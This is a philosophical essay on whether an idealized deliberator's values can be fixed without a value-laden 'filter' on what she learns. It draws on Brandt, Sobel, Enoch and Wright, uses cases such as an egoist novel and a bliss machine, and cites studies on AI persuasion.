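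The last of the 2026 experiments illustrates the problem. Participants who talked with an AI gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group did, while professional canvassers raised about 7 pence more. Most people would be pleased with that result, but the measurements would have looked equally impressive if the AI had been collecting for a fraud.

These participants also differ from an idealized deliberator. They had perhaps a quarter of an hour, and they were mostly revising opinions about policy, not deciding whether other people matter. The deliberator knows which claims are false and can think about the rest for as long as she likes. The experiments do show that a claim's power to persuade ordinary people is a poor guide to whether it is true. The deliberator would be immune to the false claims, but nobody has tested whether she would also be immune to a very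 large number of true ones that all favored the same side.

### Influence that would work for anything

Another test is whether the content of the input made any difference. If an orator could convince people of anything, or a pattern of flashing pixels could install whatever belief its designer chose, their coming to believe something doesn't count in its favor, because they could have been made just as sure of the opposite.

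This test explains what is wrong in a case that Gorin takes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Beth is an academic whose dean wants her to work harder. He hires a team of psychologists, who find out what motivates her, brainwash her into being a highly productive scholar and remove the values that held her back. The same team could presumably have made her idle, or passionate about stamp collecting. We can object to what they did without deciding how hard academics should work.

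The AI persuaders look suspicious on this test because they argued for whichever positions the researchers assigned them, on the left or the right. But their method was the same only in general outline, since arguing for a different policy required different claims, and the case for some policies is probably weaker. Jurors may likewise learn something from a good barrister even though she could have argued the other side.

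The egoist novel passes the test because it influences readers through its content. An equally good novel on an unrelated subject would not make anybody an egoist. This is a serious gap in the test, since the most worrying inputs for an idealized deliberator may be ideas that take hold of people because of their content.

The machine is harder to classify. Strong enough reward signals might make people treasure almost any activity that came with them, including counting blades of grass, and in that respect it resembles the pixels. But the users treasure the bliss itself, and if bliss is the content, replacing it would change the result. So whether the machine passes depends on which part of the experience we vary.

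The test also counts against attachments that most people would want to keep. Someone who grew up in Leeds may love Leeds, and she would have loved Hull if her parents had moved there. People come to love their families in much the same way. She might not have grown fond of a town where everyone was cruel to her, but a strict version of the test would still remove a good part of what makes her who she is.

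One could answer that beliefs should depend on their content in a way that love of a town need not. The usual reason for distrusting the orator is that his method works equally well for true and false conclusions, so it is no guide to the truth. That reason applies to beliefs about arithmetic and, on the tracking view, to values as well. Anyone who holds the constitutive view needs a different reason to object to the orator.

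### Going around reason

Perhaps the objection to the orator and the dean's psychologists is that they influence people without engaging their reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as a form of trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. The third matters least here, because nobody is pressuring the deliberator.

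Taken literally, "bypassing reason" means influencing a person without engaging their reasoning, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people imagine. The egoist novel does not bypass reason in this sense, because its readers follow it, think it over and agree. The machine probably does bypass reason, because the reward signals raise the users' opinion of it without giving them anything to think about. But tasting pineapple for the first time can change a person's opinion of pineapple in a similar way.

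A looser version would count any influence that isn't itself a reason. This covers more manipulators, but also many influences that seem innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic warnings about smoking, which can affect people who already know all the facts. Appeals to the Golden Rule also work partly through feeling, because the listener imagines being on the receiving end of what he is about to do. The slaveholder could benefit from such an appeal.

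We might therefore count suitable feelings as part of reason. Fear of a real danger would then be rational, unlike panic about an imaginary one. Robert Noggle defended an account along these lines in 1996. In his account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion does if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if a person dwells too much on something that matters less to her choice.

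This gives a plausible diagnosis of the civil servant, who is paying too much attention to the lake. But to apply it to the novel, we would have to know how much attention a person should pay to her own interests compared with everyone else's, which is what an altruist and an egoist already disagree about.

Gorin offers counterexamples to several more precise versions of the idea. On one version, a person's rational capacities exist to help her achieve the ends she already has, and a manipulator prevents them from doing this. Ms. Jackson's doctor fits this description, because she wants every chance of a longer life and his choice of figures leads her to refuse such a chance.

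Gorin's next character, Jacques, does not fit it. Jacques believes in God, and believes that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, looks for the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques considers them carefully, accepts them and kills himself. Jacques reasoned well given his other beliefs, but James still seems to have manipulated him.

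One reply is that reason exists to guide people towards what they really have reason to do, whatever they now want or believe. On this view, Jacques was wrong to think that a godless life isn't worth living, and James took advantage of the mistake. But Gorin has a counterexample to this version too. A man plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months, and prepares by giving her only sound arguments and sensible advice. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks the man was manipulating her throughout, although she had good reason to believe what he told her. Gorin concludes that people can manipulate each other using only good reasons and sound arguments.

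This conclusion matters less for a filter than for a theory of manipulation. The would-be liar is at fault for his plan, but his victim ends up better informed. Corruption is a change in the person affected, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. The novelist may be entirely sincere, and the engineers who built the machine may use it themselves.

The disagreement about what reason is for matters much more. If its purpose is to serve the ends a person already has, it provides no standard for judging a change in her most basic ends, which is the kind of change the novel brings about. If its purpose is to guide her towards what she ought to care about, we have to know what she ought to care about before we can tell whether the novel has interfered. But on the constitutive view, the idealized deliberator was supposed to provide that knowledge.

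### The person before and the person after

The discussion so far has not considered what the altruist herself wants. She does not want to become an egoist, and the woman who values friendship above pleasure does not want to end up in a machine. If a change is corrupting whenever the earlier self would reject it, both cases count as corruption, which is probably how most people feel about them. Beth would presumably have objected to the dean's plan as well. This test depends only on what the person wanted beforehand, so we can apply it without deciding whether altruism is better than egoism.

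Unfortunately, this filter also shields the slaveholder from the abolitionists' arguments. He would be appalled to hear that he will one day free his slaves and give speeches urging his neighbors to do the same. An eight-year-old boy may be just as appalled to hear that he will enjoy kissing when he grows up. People often reject a change because they can't yet see what is good about it.

If we try to be fairer by letting the slaveholder hear the arguments before we ask him, and they convince him, he will answer as an abolitionist and approve. The altruist will likewise approve if the novel convinces her before she judges it. So the earlier self must judge either without the thing that might have convinced her or after it has convinced her. A summary doesn't avoid this problem. If it leaves out whatever makes the novel convincing, it isn't a fair hearing, and if it keeps that in, it will presumably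 turn her into an egoist too.

The alternative is to ask her afterwards and treat the change as corrupting if she regrets it. Someone who joins a cult at twenty and leaves at thirty, furious about the lost decade, gives us good evidence that the recruiters misled her, because she knows what membership was like and has had time to think about it. The former slaveholder is glad that he changed, so this test does not exclude the case for abolition.

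However, the novel's readers and the machine's users are also glad. A thorough enough change removes the values that might have led a person to regret it. When the psychologists removed whatever had been holding Beth back, they probably also removed whatever would have made her resent them. Expert brainwashing would therefore pass this test, though clumsy brainwashing would not. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, discusses the related inference from expecting to be glad of a choice to concluding that one should make it. The altruist can make that inference about the novel, since she knows she will be glad she read it, but this doesn't seem to give her much reason to start reading.

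People can also regret real discoveries. A man who looks into how his grandfather made his money, and stops admiring him, may wish he had left the papers in the attic, even though he doesn't believe he was right before. We could avoid this problem by asking whether he rejects his new opinion instead of whether he regrets acquiring it. But the egoists don't reject theirs, so this test wouldn't exclude the novel.

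Waiting might help, because the effects of persuasion can fade. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants in the later experiments on political attitudes, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

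A change of opinion can fade without the person regretting it, though. People forget good arguments as well as bad ones, and a participant who has drifted back to her old opinion may have no view about the conversation that briefly changed it. The bliss machine's users might also lose interest after a year away from it. That could mean the machine had distorted their judgment, or only that they no longer remember what it was like.

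Combining the two selves' opinions does not help either. The earlier self objects to the novel and the later self approves of it, and the slaveholder's two selves disagree about abolition in the same way. A filter that requires both selves' approval therefore excludes both inputs, while one that requires only the later self's approval admits both.

### Which tests depend on a view about values

An outsider with no opinion about how to live could apply several of these tests. He could check whether the claims are true and the arguments valid, whether the same method would have worked with other content, and whether the person reasoned about the input at all. He could also ask what she wanted before and whether she regrets the change now. Some of this would be hard to find out, but none of it requires him to know whether altruism is better than egoism.

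To correct the tests' mistakes, he would need views about value. To object to the figures that Ms. Jackson's doctor chose, he must say what is relevant to her decision. He can base that on her own wish to live longer, but he can't do the same with the novel, because it changes her wishes. If he wants to exclude the orator and still allow people to love their home towns, he must explain why that attachment is worth having even though which town they love is largely an accident. If he allows graphic warnings about smoking but not every appeal to fear, he must decide which feelings are appropriate.

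Accounts on which corruption interferes with a person's response to good reasons must start with a view about which reasons are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there are many notions of reason, including objective, subjective, moral and prudential ones, and that these accounts are hard to assess until their defenders choose among them. A subjective notion would refer back to the person's current values, while an objective one would require an outsider to say what she ought to value.

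There is a fact about what the earlier and later selves each think, but not about which of them should overrule the other. Giving the altruist's present self a veto excludes the novel, while letting her later self decide admits it. Neither rule mentions altruism or egoism, but in her case the first favors altruism and the second favors egoism.

Two people could therefore agree about the novel's content, how carefully its readers thought about it, what those readers wanted before and how they feel now, and still disagree about whether it corrupted anyone. Only the tracking view clearly gives them a further fact to argue about, which is whether other people's welfare really matters.

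## Filters meant to be free of values

The simplest way to avoid choosing what a deliberator may learn is to let her learn everything. Nobody then has to decide whether the egoist novel corrupts its readers, because she reads it along with every other book. The policy also has some appeal for people who hold the constitutive view. Once the deliberator knows every fact, she has no reason to wait for more information before deciding, and what she wants from then on is up to her.

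### One mind and many lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), an article that tests Yudkowsky's proposal against Sobel's objections, traces two of them to the claims that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. For example, a woman who has spent forty years in a silent convent can take a job on a trading floor, but she can't find out what the job is like for someone who has never lived anywhere quieter.

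Sobel thinks the most plausible way around this is an amnesia model. The deliberator lives each possible life in turn, loses her memory before the next one starts, and gets all her memories back at the end. But she will then remember working on a trading floor as someone who also remembers living in a convent, which may be quite unlike the experience of working there. The process might also drive her mad. Requiring her to stay sane does not help if nobody who resembled the actual woman could stay sane through it.

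His other two objections don't depend on amnesia. The first is that a person's outlook changes over time, so her fully informed self at thirty might give different advice from her fully informed self at sixty. Choosing one of them looks arbitrary, and combining their advice requires some way to weigh their concerns against each other. The second is that a deliberator who has lived the best possible lives may conclude that her actual self would be better off dead, much as someone might think this about her own life after a severe brain injury. She would be judging her actual self's life by how far it fell short of those lives, even though it might still be a good one.

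In a comment below *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky answers that a well-constructed deliberator would rank outcomes directly, instead of experiencing them as gains or losses from her own position. She would then have no reason to see an ordinary life as a catastrophe. He also doubts that a person who has lived a life always judges it correctly. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. He would rather judge the experience by his current values. This is sensible for heroin, but it is no longer a policy of admitting all information, because what he can learn from later experiences now depends on his current values.

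The article itself suggests simulating many versions of a person, starting from different ages and developing along different paths, and appointing some of them to a parliament where they vote and trade. No member has to live every life or lose her memory, but none has the experience to compare her life with all the others. Appointing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad" if most possible lives would drive the person insane. Deciding which versions are fit to sit in the parliament, however, means choosing a filter.

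In *Against utilitarianism*, an online commentary on Sobel's paper, Gwern thinks Sobel asks too much, because a deliberator who may make mistakes doesn't need to have lived every life and can occasionally contradict herself. This is a good reply for anyone who uses the deliberator as evidence, as Yudkowsky's proposal arguably does, since evidence only has to be reasonably accurate. It works less well on the constitutive view. The deliberator could still be wrong about what a life is like, but no independent fact could make her final preferences wrong, so if they conflict, the person's good is unsettled.

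Gwern also complains that Sobel gives the deliberator human weaknesses. Human psychology is only one of many that the laws of physics allow, and a different sort of mind might remember a thousand lives calmly. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questions whether such a mind could still prefer anything. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, explains the difficulty by comparing two choices. Someone who chooses licorice ice cream over peach keeps the tastes she had before. Someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change character so completely between them that she would have no character of her own with which to prefer either.

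Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He suggests that Rosati might accept an account on which full information means everything a person is capable of knowing. This would keep the deliberator recognizably human, but her limitations would then be the filter. For example, a man with no capacity for sympathy would never learn what his cruelty is like for other people.

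### A fully informed stranger

Suppose a mind that knew everything could exist and have preferences. A man called Joe asks a computer to work out what he would want if he had all the information there is, and holding that much information turns out to take a brain as large as a galaxy. The ideal world of this "galaxy Joe" contains no people or animals, only light bouncing between countless microscopic mirrors. He explains that the mirrors are carrying out a tremendously valuable calculation for which humans have no concept. It is a little like happiness, although nothing in it is conscious. Joe was thinking of making a world full of contented puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that this would be an appalling waste.

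If full information determines what is valuable relative to Joe, he should choose the mirrors. He may reasonably wonder whether galaxy Joe has discovered something wonderful or just turned into something else. The advice isn't wrong just because it is strange, since the slaveholder would have found his abolitionist self strange too. But the slaveholder could have followed the case for abolition step by step, while no explanation Joe could understand would lead him to choose the mirrors. In Yudkowsky's terms, this volition is about as distant as a volition can be.

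We could also start with a dog and add information until it had a brain the size of a galaxy. Few people would consult the enlarged dog about whether to put the original dog down. Anyone who would trust galaxy Joe but not the galaxy-sized dog has to explain the difference by something other than knowledge, because both know everything.

Full information may still be possible, but these arguments suggest that a mind able to take in everything would be too unlike the actual person for its wishes to count as hers. If so, a theorist who wants the deliberator to be recognizably her has to select what it learns, and can only hope to do so without relying on values.

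### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) contains the most detailed attempt at a value-free filter. He wanted to replace talk of what is good with talk of what is rationally desired, and to identify rational desires by a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett warns in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the name is misleading. Brandt took from therapy only the parts that confront a patient with facts and logic.

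The procedure begins with the available information, which Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, describes as the propositions accepted by the science of the person's day, factual propositions justified by publicly accessible evidence, and the principles of logic. An item is relevant if representing it would have a specific effect on the person's desires. The person's own psychology determines which items count, so nobody has to judge what matters to his decision.

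The person then represents each relevant item to himself repeatedly, in an "ideally vivid way", and at an appropriate time. Brandt bars from this process the prestige of other people, evaluative language, external reward or punishment, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, because he thought each could introduce values. A slaveholder undergoing cognitive psychotherapy could therefore learn what became of a family after an auction, but the account couldn't use the word "wicked" or rely on the reputation of a preacher he reveres.

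Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this treatment or arise from it, and irrational if it would not survive. He applies the test even to intrinsic desires. He describes the process as "value-free reflection", and its steps include no claims about what anyone ought to want.

The procedure handles some of the difficult cases fairly well. It excludes the orator's reputation and most of his adjectives. The ban on artificially induced feelings seems to cover the bliss machine. The egoist novel is fiction, so most of it isn't available information, although someone could presumably compile true accounts of contented egoists. The procedure handles the civil servant's case less well, because the lake house counts as relevant and Brandt would have him picture it vividly and often.

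Limiting the information to the science of the day can also make what is good for people depend on when they live. Loeb, in a passage that Gwern quotes, objects that it would lead to "an implausibly relativized account of individual good". Suppose a man in 1930 loves smoking for its own sake. His desire might survive every fact that the science of his time accepted, while his grandson's identical desire might not survive what scientists knew in 1980. Smoking would then be good for the grandfather and bad for the grandson, even if it gave them the same disease. Brandt could avoid this by including later discoveries, but the stock of information would then start growing back toward all there is to know.

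Sennett is more troubled by desires that no information can change. He describes an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends. If the craving would survive any number of vivid reminders, Brandt has to call it rational. Brandt anticipated and accepted this result, remarking that some desires are learned so firmly at an early age that they may resist extinction, and that his definition counts them as rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake, because such cravings seem to be clear cases of irrationality. He objects that Brandt considers only how a person would respond to the facts, not how he should respond.

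Sennett considers adding a third category as a remedy: non-rational desires, which information doesn't affect either way. Brandt could then stop calling the craving rational, but he still couldn't call it irrational without a standard for the proper response to losing one's family. It is hard to see how he could state such a standard without saying that a family matters more than a drink. Keeping values out therefore seems to require him to accept the alcoholic's craving.

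It is doubtful that Brandt kept values out of his procedure. It assumes that desires should be tested only against facts and logic, and Sennett objects that Brandt builds this view of rationality into his definitions without arguing for it. Someone who learned a good deal from a friend telling her that she was being cruel will not think a ban on evaluative language is neutral. She may say that "cruel" was the most accurate word. Brandt's defender can answer that the friend could have described the same behavior without evaluative words and let her draw her own conclusion, but she might not have drawn it.

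### One fact and many pictures

Velleman's paper is often cited for the further objection that a single fact can be vividly represented in many ways, with different effects on desire. Suppose a woman has $10,000 and is deciding between buying a grand piano and donating mosquito nets, which she knows would probably save two children. She can picture a small girl sitting up in bed after a fever, two marks on a chart of several hundred thousand deaths, or the same girl at forty, unhappy in her job. Each fairly represents what the nets might achieve, and she can make each as vivid as she likes. But picturing the girl in bed may lead her to give up the piano, while picturing the chart may leave her wanting it as much as ever.

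Brandt's vividness requirement doesn't determine which picture she should use, because it concerns how strong the picture is, not what it shows. His ban on evaluative language doesn't help either, since none of the pictures contains any. A designer could choose the format that gives the children's lives their proper weight, and so avoid what Bostrom calls an evocation hazard, only if the designer knew what that weight was.

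She might instead use every picture in turn, but the supply is endless, so someone would have to decide how many show children and how many show pianos. Using equal numbers for each option would still require deciding whether the two children count as one item or two. Brandt could reply that the differences would wear off with enough repetition. This is possible, but repetition might also wear away her concern for the children, and the procedure doesn't distinguish a reaction that fades because it was excessive from one that fades because she is used to it.

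### The same things in another order

Even if everyone agreed on the items and the pictures, the deliberator would still have to take them in one at a time. Her final values are path-dependent if they depend on the order in which she learns the same items. In the earlier notation, this means that *V(p, s)* differs from *V(p, s′)* for some pair of sequences *s* and *s′* that contain the same items in different orders. Ten items can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and a rule about which truths to admit doesn't determine which order to use.

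Suppose the altruist is going to read the egoist novel and also spend a year nursing her dying father. If she nurses him first, she may find the novel glib. If she reads the novel first, she may spend the year resenting him and finish it more of an egoist than before. Either way, she has had both experiences, and she may remember them equally well.

An ideal reasoner can avoid this problem for factual beliefs. If she updates by conditionalization, learning *e₁* and then *e₂* leaves her confidence in a hypothesis *h* at *P(h | e₁ and e₂)*, the same as learning them in the reverse order. There is no comparable guarantee for her values, because what she takes from an experience depends partly on what she cares about when it begins. Better reasoning about facts could therefore leave her values just as path-dependent.

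Experiments by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman suggest that expertise in moral reasoning does little to stop the order of scenarios from affecting people's judgments. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they presented moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and to two comparison groups without that training. Some scenarios came from the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway vehicle by diverting it toward one person or by pushing one person into its path. Order affected all the groups' judgments to a similar extent. The researchers also asked about general principles, such as whether harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, and the philosophers' answers depended substantially on the order in which they had read the scenarios.

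In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman again found order effects among philosophers. The effects were no smaller among those who reported expertise on the issues, or among participants who had to pause and were encouraged to think about other versions of the case. These people were judging a few short puzzles, but an idealized deliberator would have far longer to compare her answers and notice that they didn't match. The result about principles is more worrying for her, because if the first few cases she meets can influence which principle she adopts, she may apply that principle to all the later ones.

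Sobel's ice-cream tester deals with order effects by varying the order, which works because she can cleanse her palate and start again. The altruist can't erase the effects of a year with her father unless we bring back the amnesia model. We could instead imagine many copies of her, each taking the items in a different order, and keep only the values on which they all agree. If the copies agreed on nearly everything, the order wouldn't matter much. But nobody knows how much they would agree, and if half of them became egoists, the theorist would need some reason to prefer one half's history to the other's.

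### Borrowing standards from science

More information may not resolve conflicts among the things a person wants for their own sake. She might know everything about the piano and the nets and still be torn between them. Many philosophers would have her seek reflective equilibrium by adjusting her general principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together. To do that, she has to decide how much a simple, elegant principle should count against a strong conviction about one case.

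One proposal is to strike this balance in whatever way works best in science and mathematics, where answers can be checked. We could give several versions of the deliberator a large set of problems with known solutions, such as old medical cases and proven theorems. The version with the best score would use the same habits of reasoning to work out her values. The people who set the problems wouldn't need any opinion about how to live.

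Some of these habits, such as checking arithmetic, noticing contradictions and not counting the same evidence twice, will help a deliberator serve almost any set of values.

It is less clear why the rest of them should govern her values. Suppose scientists are right to favor simple theories because the truth has often turned out to be simple. On the tracking view, the truth about value might be simple too, although success in physics is rather indirect evidence for that. On the constitutive view, there is no independent truth that a simple principle could be closer to. A person could consistently reason like a physicist about the physical world and quite differently about what to care about.

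A father might find that nearly all his judgments fit the principle that everyone's happiness counts equally, except that he cares far more about his own daughter. A scientist with a hundred measurements close to a smooth curve and one far from it might well suspect the instrument, and a deliberator with her habits might treat the father's extra concern for his daughter as a faulty reading. The scientist's suspicion is reasonable because the instrument can get a real quantity wrong. But the father's love isn't an attempt to measure anything, at least on the constitutive view, so it is hard to say what would make it an error.

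Consistency seems a safer standard to import, but it often settles less than people hope. Suppose the woman with the $10,000 thinks she would have to rescue a drowning child even if it ruined an expensive coat. She also thinks she may buy the coat instead of giving the money to save a child abroad, and she can find no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These three opinions can't all be true, so she has to give one up. A mathematician who derives a contradiction knows that at least one of his assumptions is false and can look for other evidence to find out which, but the woman has only her other convictions to go on.

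She may answer that she doesn't need a justification from science, because she already values simplicity and consistency when she thinks about how to live. That would be a good reason for her idealized self to use them, but it depends on her values. Someone who cared more about loyalty to particular people could ask for a different filter on the same grounds.

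## The circularity argument, premise by premise

The woman with the $10,000 might choose a filter because she likes simple principles, while someone who cares more about loyalty might choose a different one. If every choice of filter depends on the chooser's values, consulting an idealized deliberator looks circular. Numbering the premises of this argument makes it easier to assess.

1. What is valuable for a person is whatever her idealized deliberator ends up valuing.
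2. Different filters lead the deliberator to different values.
3. Choosing among filters requires a standard of corruption, which separates inputs that damage her values from inputs that teach her something.
4. Any adequate standard of corruption is evaluative.
5. The only evaluative standard available is the one we wanted the deliberator to provide.

If all five premises are true, nobody can choose a filter until the deliberator has finished deliberating, which she can't begin until somebody has chosen one. Suppose the altruist asks whether her idealized self should read the egoist novel. That depends on whether becoming an egoist would corrupt her, which depends on whether other people's welfare is valuable for her. By premise 1, that depends on what her idealized self ends up valuing, which depends on whether that self reads the novel.

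### Values that don't wait for the deliberator

Premise 1 is the constitutive view, so anyone who holds the tracking view rejects it. She also rejects premise 5, since she thinks there are facts about value that don't depend on the deliberator. She can test a filter on questions whose answers she already knows, much as we test a repaired watch against another clock. If a filter leaves the idealized slaveholder content with slavery, she discards it. She can then use the remaining filters on harder questions, such as how much the woman with the $10,000 should give to strangers.

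This test isn't circular, because the answers to the easy questions don't come from the deliberator. But the theorist has to be right about them. A slaveholder designing the same test might also have counted slavery as an easy question, but given the opposite answer. On the tracking view, then, the difficulty is one of evidence, and it faces everyone who believes in independent truths about value, whether or not they consult deliberators.

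One can also reject premise 1 and still hold that a person's good depends on her desires. Sobel discusses Donald Hubin's proposal that only what a person actually wants for its own sake has authority. On this view, disappointment at getting something is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. Information then corrects her choice of means, as it does for Fred, but not her ends. No truth could corrupt her, so she wouldn't need a filter.

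This is hard to apply because we find out what people want for its own sake largely by seeing how they respond when they learn things. It would work well if we could identify the altruist's ends some other way, since we could then give her every truth there is and ignore any change in what she cared about. Hubin's proposal also implies that if the slaveholder really doesn't care about the people he owns, he has no reason to start.

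### Agreement between filters

Premise 2 is false if the choice of filter makes no difference to the deliberator's final values. This can't hold across all possible filters, since one might admit only the egoist novel and another only the lives of the saints. A defender of convergence must mean that all reasonable filters lead to the same final values. She then needs a standard for what is reasonable, but a fairly loose one might do, because it is easier to agree that nobody should form her values from a single novel than to agree on the best reading list.

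She doesn't need the filters to agree about everything, either. She could say that something is valuable for a person if the person would value it under every reasonable filter, not valuable if the person would value it under none, and unsettled otherwise. We tolerate a similar vagueness about who counts as bald. The different versions of the woman with the $10,000 might disagree about pianos and mosquito nets but all agree that she shouldn't burn the money.

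However, how much remains settled depends on which filters are in *R*. Adding a filter can never increase the number of things the woman would value under all of them, and may well reduce it. Suppose 97 of 100 filters leave the altruist an altruist and the other three make her an egoist. Whether the value of other people's welfare is settled for her then depends on whether those three are reasonable, which is what the argument was about. Going by the majority wouldn't help, because there is no natural way to count filters. We could turn three filters that admit the novel into three hundred by varying what she has for breakfast before reading it.

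Even agreement among filters might not reassure the altruist. Suppose the novel makes an egoist of anyone who reads it, whatever else she has read or done, and in whatever order. Every filter that admits the novel would then produce an egoist, which is what the altruist feared. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* quotes Simon Blackburn on a similar case. If everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, he writes, "it just means that everybody has deteriorated". Someone who holds the tracking view can say the same about the egoists. On the constitutive view, the altruist can appeal only to filters that exclude the novel, and once she includes those, the filters no longer agree.

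Nobody knows how far the filters people might seriously propose would converge. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects among philosophers, which is some reason to doubt that the filters would converge.

### Enoch's challenge and Sobel's reply

Someone could reject premise 3 by choosing the filter with a coin flip, which requires no standard of corruption. But then whether friendship is valuable for a person could depend on the coin flip. A better way to reject the premise is to find a reason unrelated to corruption, such as accuracy, for preferring one filter. Whether this is possible depends partly on why anyone should idealize at all.

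Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, used the example of the watch to argue that the constitutive view gives up the natural explanation for idealizing. According to Sobel, Enoch also considers less natural explanations, such as that informed desires seem to match what is good for people better than actual desires do. Enoch thinks a theory needs some further reason in its favor, because we could invent many theories that give the same plausible answers. This objection is especially awkward for filters, because a theorist who adds one on the grounds that the civil servant would otherwise want bribes has plainly chosen it to fit an answer they already held.

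The philosopher David Lewis offers another explanation, which appeals to what people ordinarily do. When we aren't sure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully and put more trust in the desire that results. Enoch replies that we do this because we believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value and that imagination helps us detect them.

He concedes that his argument doesn't threaten a theorist who admits that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offers something better. Sobel points out that this is a large concession, since many leading defenders of idealization, including Brandt and Railton, offered their accounts as replacements of this sort. Such a revisionist could build a filter into her replacement, but she would still have to explain why it is better than a replacement with a different filter.

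Sobel illustrates his own explanation with the ice-cream test. The deliberator needs what Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of each option. Suppose a man wants to be a lighthouse keeper and has thought about the view but not the foghorn. In one sense he doesn't want that job, because he wants a quieter one that doesn't exist. Sobel says that informed desires are "more genuinely for their object". Subjectivists think that what a person wants determines what is good for her, so they have their own reason to make sure she really wants the thing in question.

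This seems a good answer to the watch example. The idealization does track what the options would be like, but not which of them is best.

Enoch also argues that subjectivists should favor actual desires by default, because a person's good shouldn't be alien to her. Sobel replies that visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange for them to find the resulting desires threatening. He adds that people are typically not alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more, but are sometimes alienated from desires they already have. This is convincing about restaurants, but the altruist is not typical. She is alienated from the desires the novel would give her, which is why she is interested in a filter.

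Sobel's defense justifies filters that keep out false beliefs, the taste of toothpaste, and the number on a wheel of fortune, because all of these make the forecast worse. It also justifies leaving out truths that don't improve the forecast. The future lighthouse keeper, for example, doesn't need to know how many bricks are in the tower. Sobel observes that Bernard Williams required only that the deliberator have no false beliefs, and that Lewis required only accurate imagination, presumably because nobody needs every truth to know what an option would be like.

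But his defense doesn't justify withholding a relevant truth because of its effect on a person's values. The civil servant's picture of the lake house is accurate. If we hide it from him, he turns down the bribe without properly understanding what he is refusing, and his preference for honesty is less genuinely a preference for its object. By Sobel's standard, that filter gives the verdict less authority.

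Suppose we change the ice-cream test so that one flavor contains a chemical that permanently alters the taster's tongue. She ranks this flavor fourth after the first spoonful and first by the time she finishes the tub. A careful double-blind tester can accurately record how she ranks every flavor before and after the change. But to name her favorite, he has to decide which of the two rankings to use, and greater accuracy won't help him decide. The egoist novel presents the same problem.

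In a footnote, Sobel disagrees with Arthur Ripstein, who argued that nobody can choose between possible idealizations without considering their results, and that doing so requires an independent standard of practical reason. The case of ordinary ice cream is a counterexample to Ripstein's claim. But Ripstein seems to be right about the flavor that alters the tongue, because the aim of an accurate forecast favors neither the earlier ranking nor the later one.

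Enoch returned to the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel. He notes that philosophers who explain value by people's responses rarely count all their actual responses, and instead privilege some. A theorist who wants a filter also privileges one set of idealized responses over another, so she has a second preference to explain.

### What an ideal judge can be like

*Normative Reasons*, another reply to Enoch, compares values with colors. Even if the color of a coat depends on how it looks to people, we can still discount some of those looks, such as how it looks under a street lamp at midnight. This comparison might help someone reject premise 4, because we can describe good light without saying which things are red. If we could likewise describe an uncorrupted deliberator without saying which things are valuable, our standard of corruption wouldn't be evaluative.

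The philosopher Crispin Wright worked out what such a description would have to be like, most fully in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he starts with an equation of this form:

If conditions *C* hold, then (*x* is *F* ↔ *S* judges that *x* is *F*)

*S* is the person judging, *F* is a quality such as being red, and the double arrow means "if and only if". The equation could be true because *S*'s judgments make things red or because *S* is good at detecting what is already red. Wright proposes four conditions that the equation must meet before we can conclude that *S*'s judgments determine which things are *F*.

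Wright's first requirement is that anyone who has the concept *F* can know the equation to be true just by reflecting on the concept. He also requires that *C* have real content and not amount to "whatever it takes" for *S* to be right, and that *C* not presuppose any facts about which things are *F*. Finally, there must be no better explanation of why the equation meets these requirements than that *S*'s judgments determine which things are *F*.

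Red meets all four requirements. For red, *C* requires an attentive person with normal eyesight who can see the object clearly in good light, such as outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. Shape fails because people have to look at an object from several angles to judge its shape, so *C* must require that the shape doesn't change in the meantime, which presupposes that the object already has one. Measuring with a ruler can also show that a visual judgment of shape is wrong. Pain meets the first three requirements but not the last, because people know their own pains directly, and that explains the equation just as well.

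Wright puts *C* at the front of the equation to avoid a problem that a chameleon can illustrate. A red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. When someone switches on the light to judge its color, it turns green. If being red meant that a thing would look red in good light, the chameleon in the dark would not have been red. Wright's equation avoids this mistake because it covers only chameleons that are already in good light.

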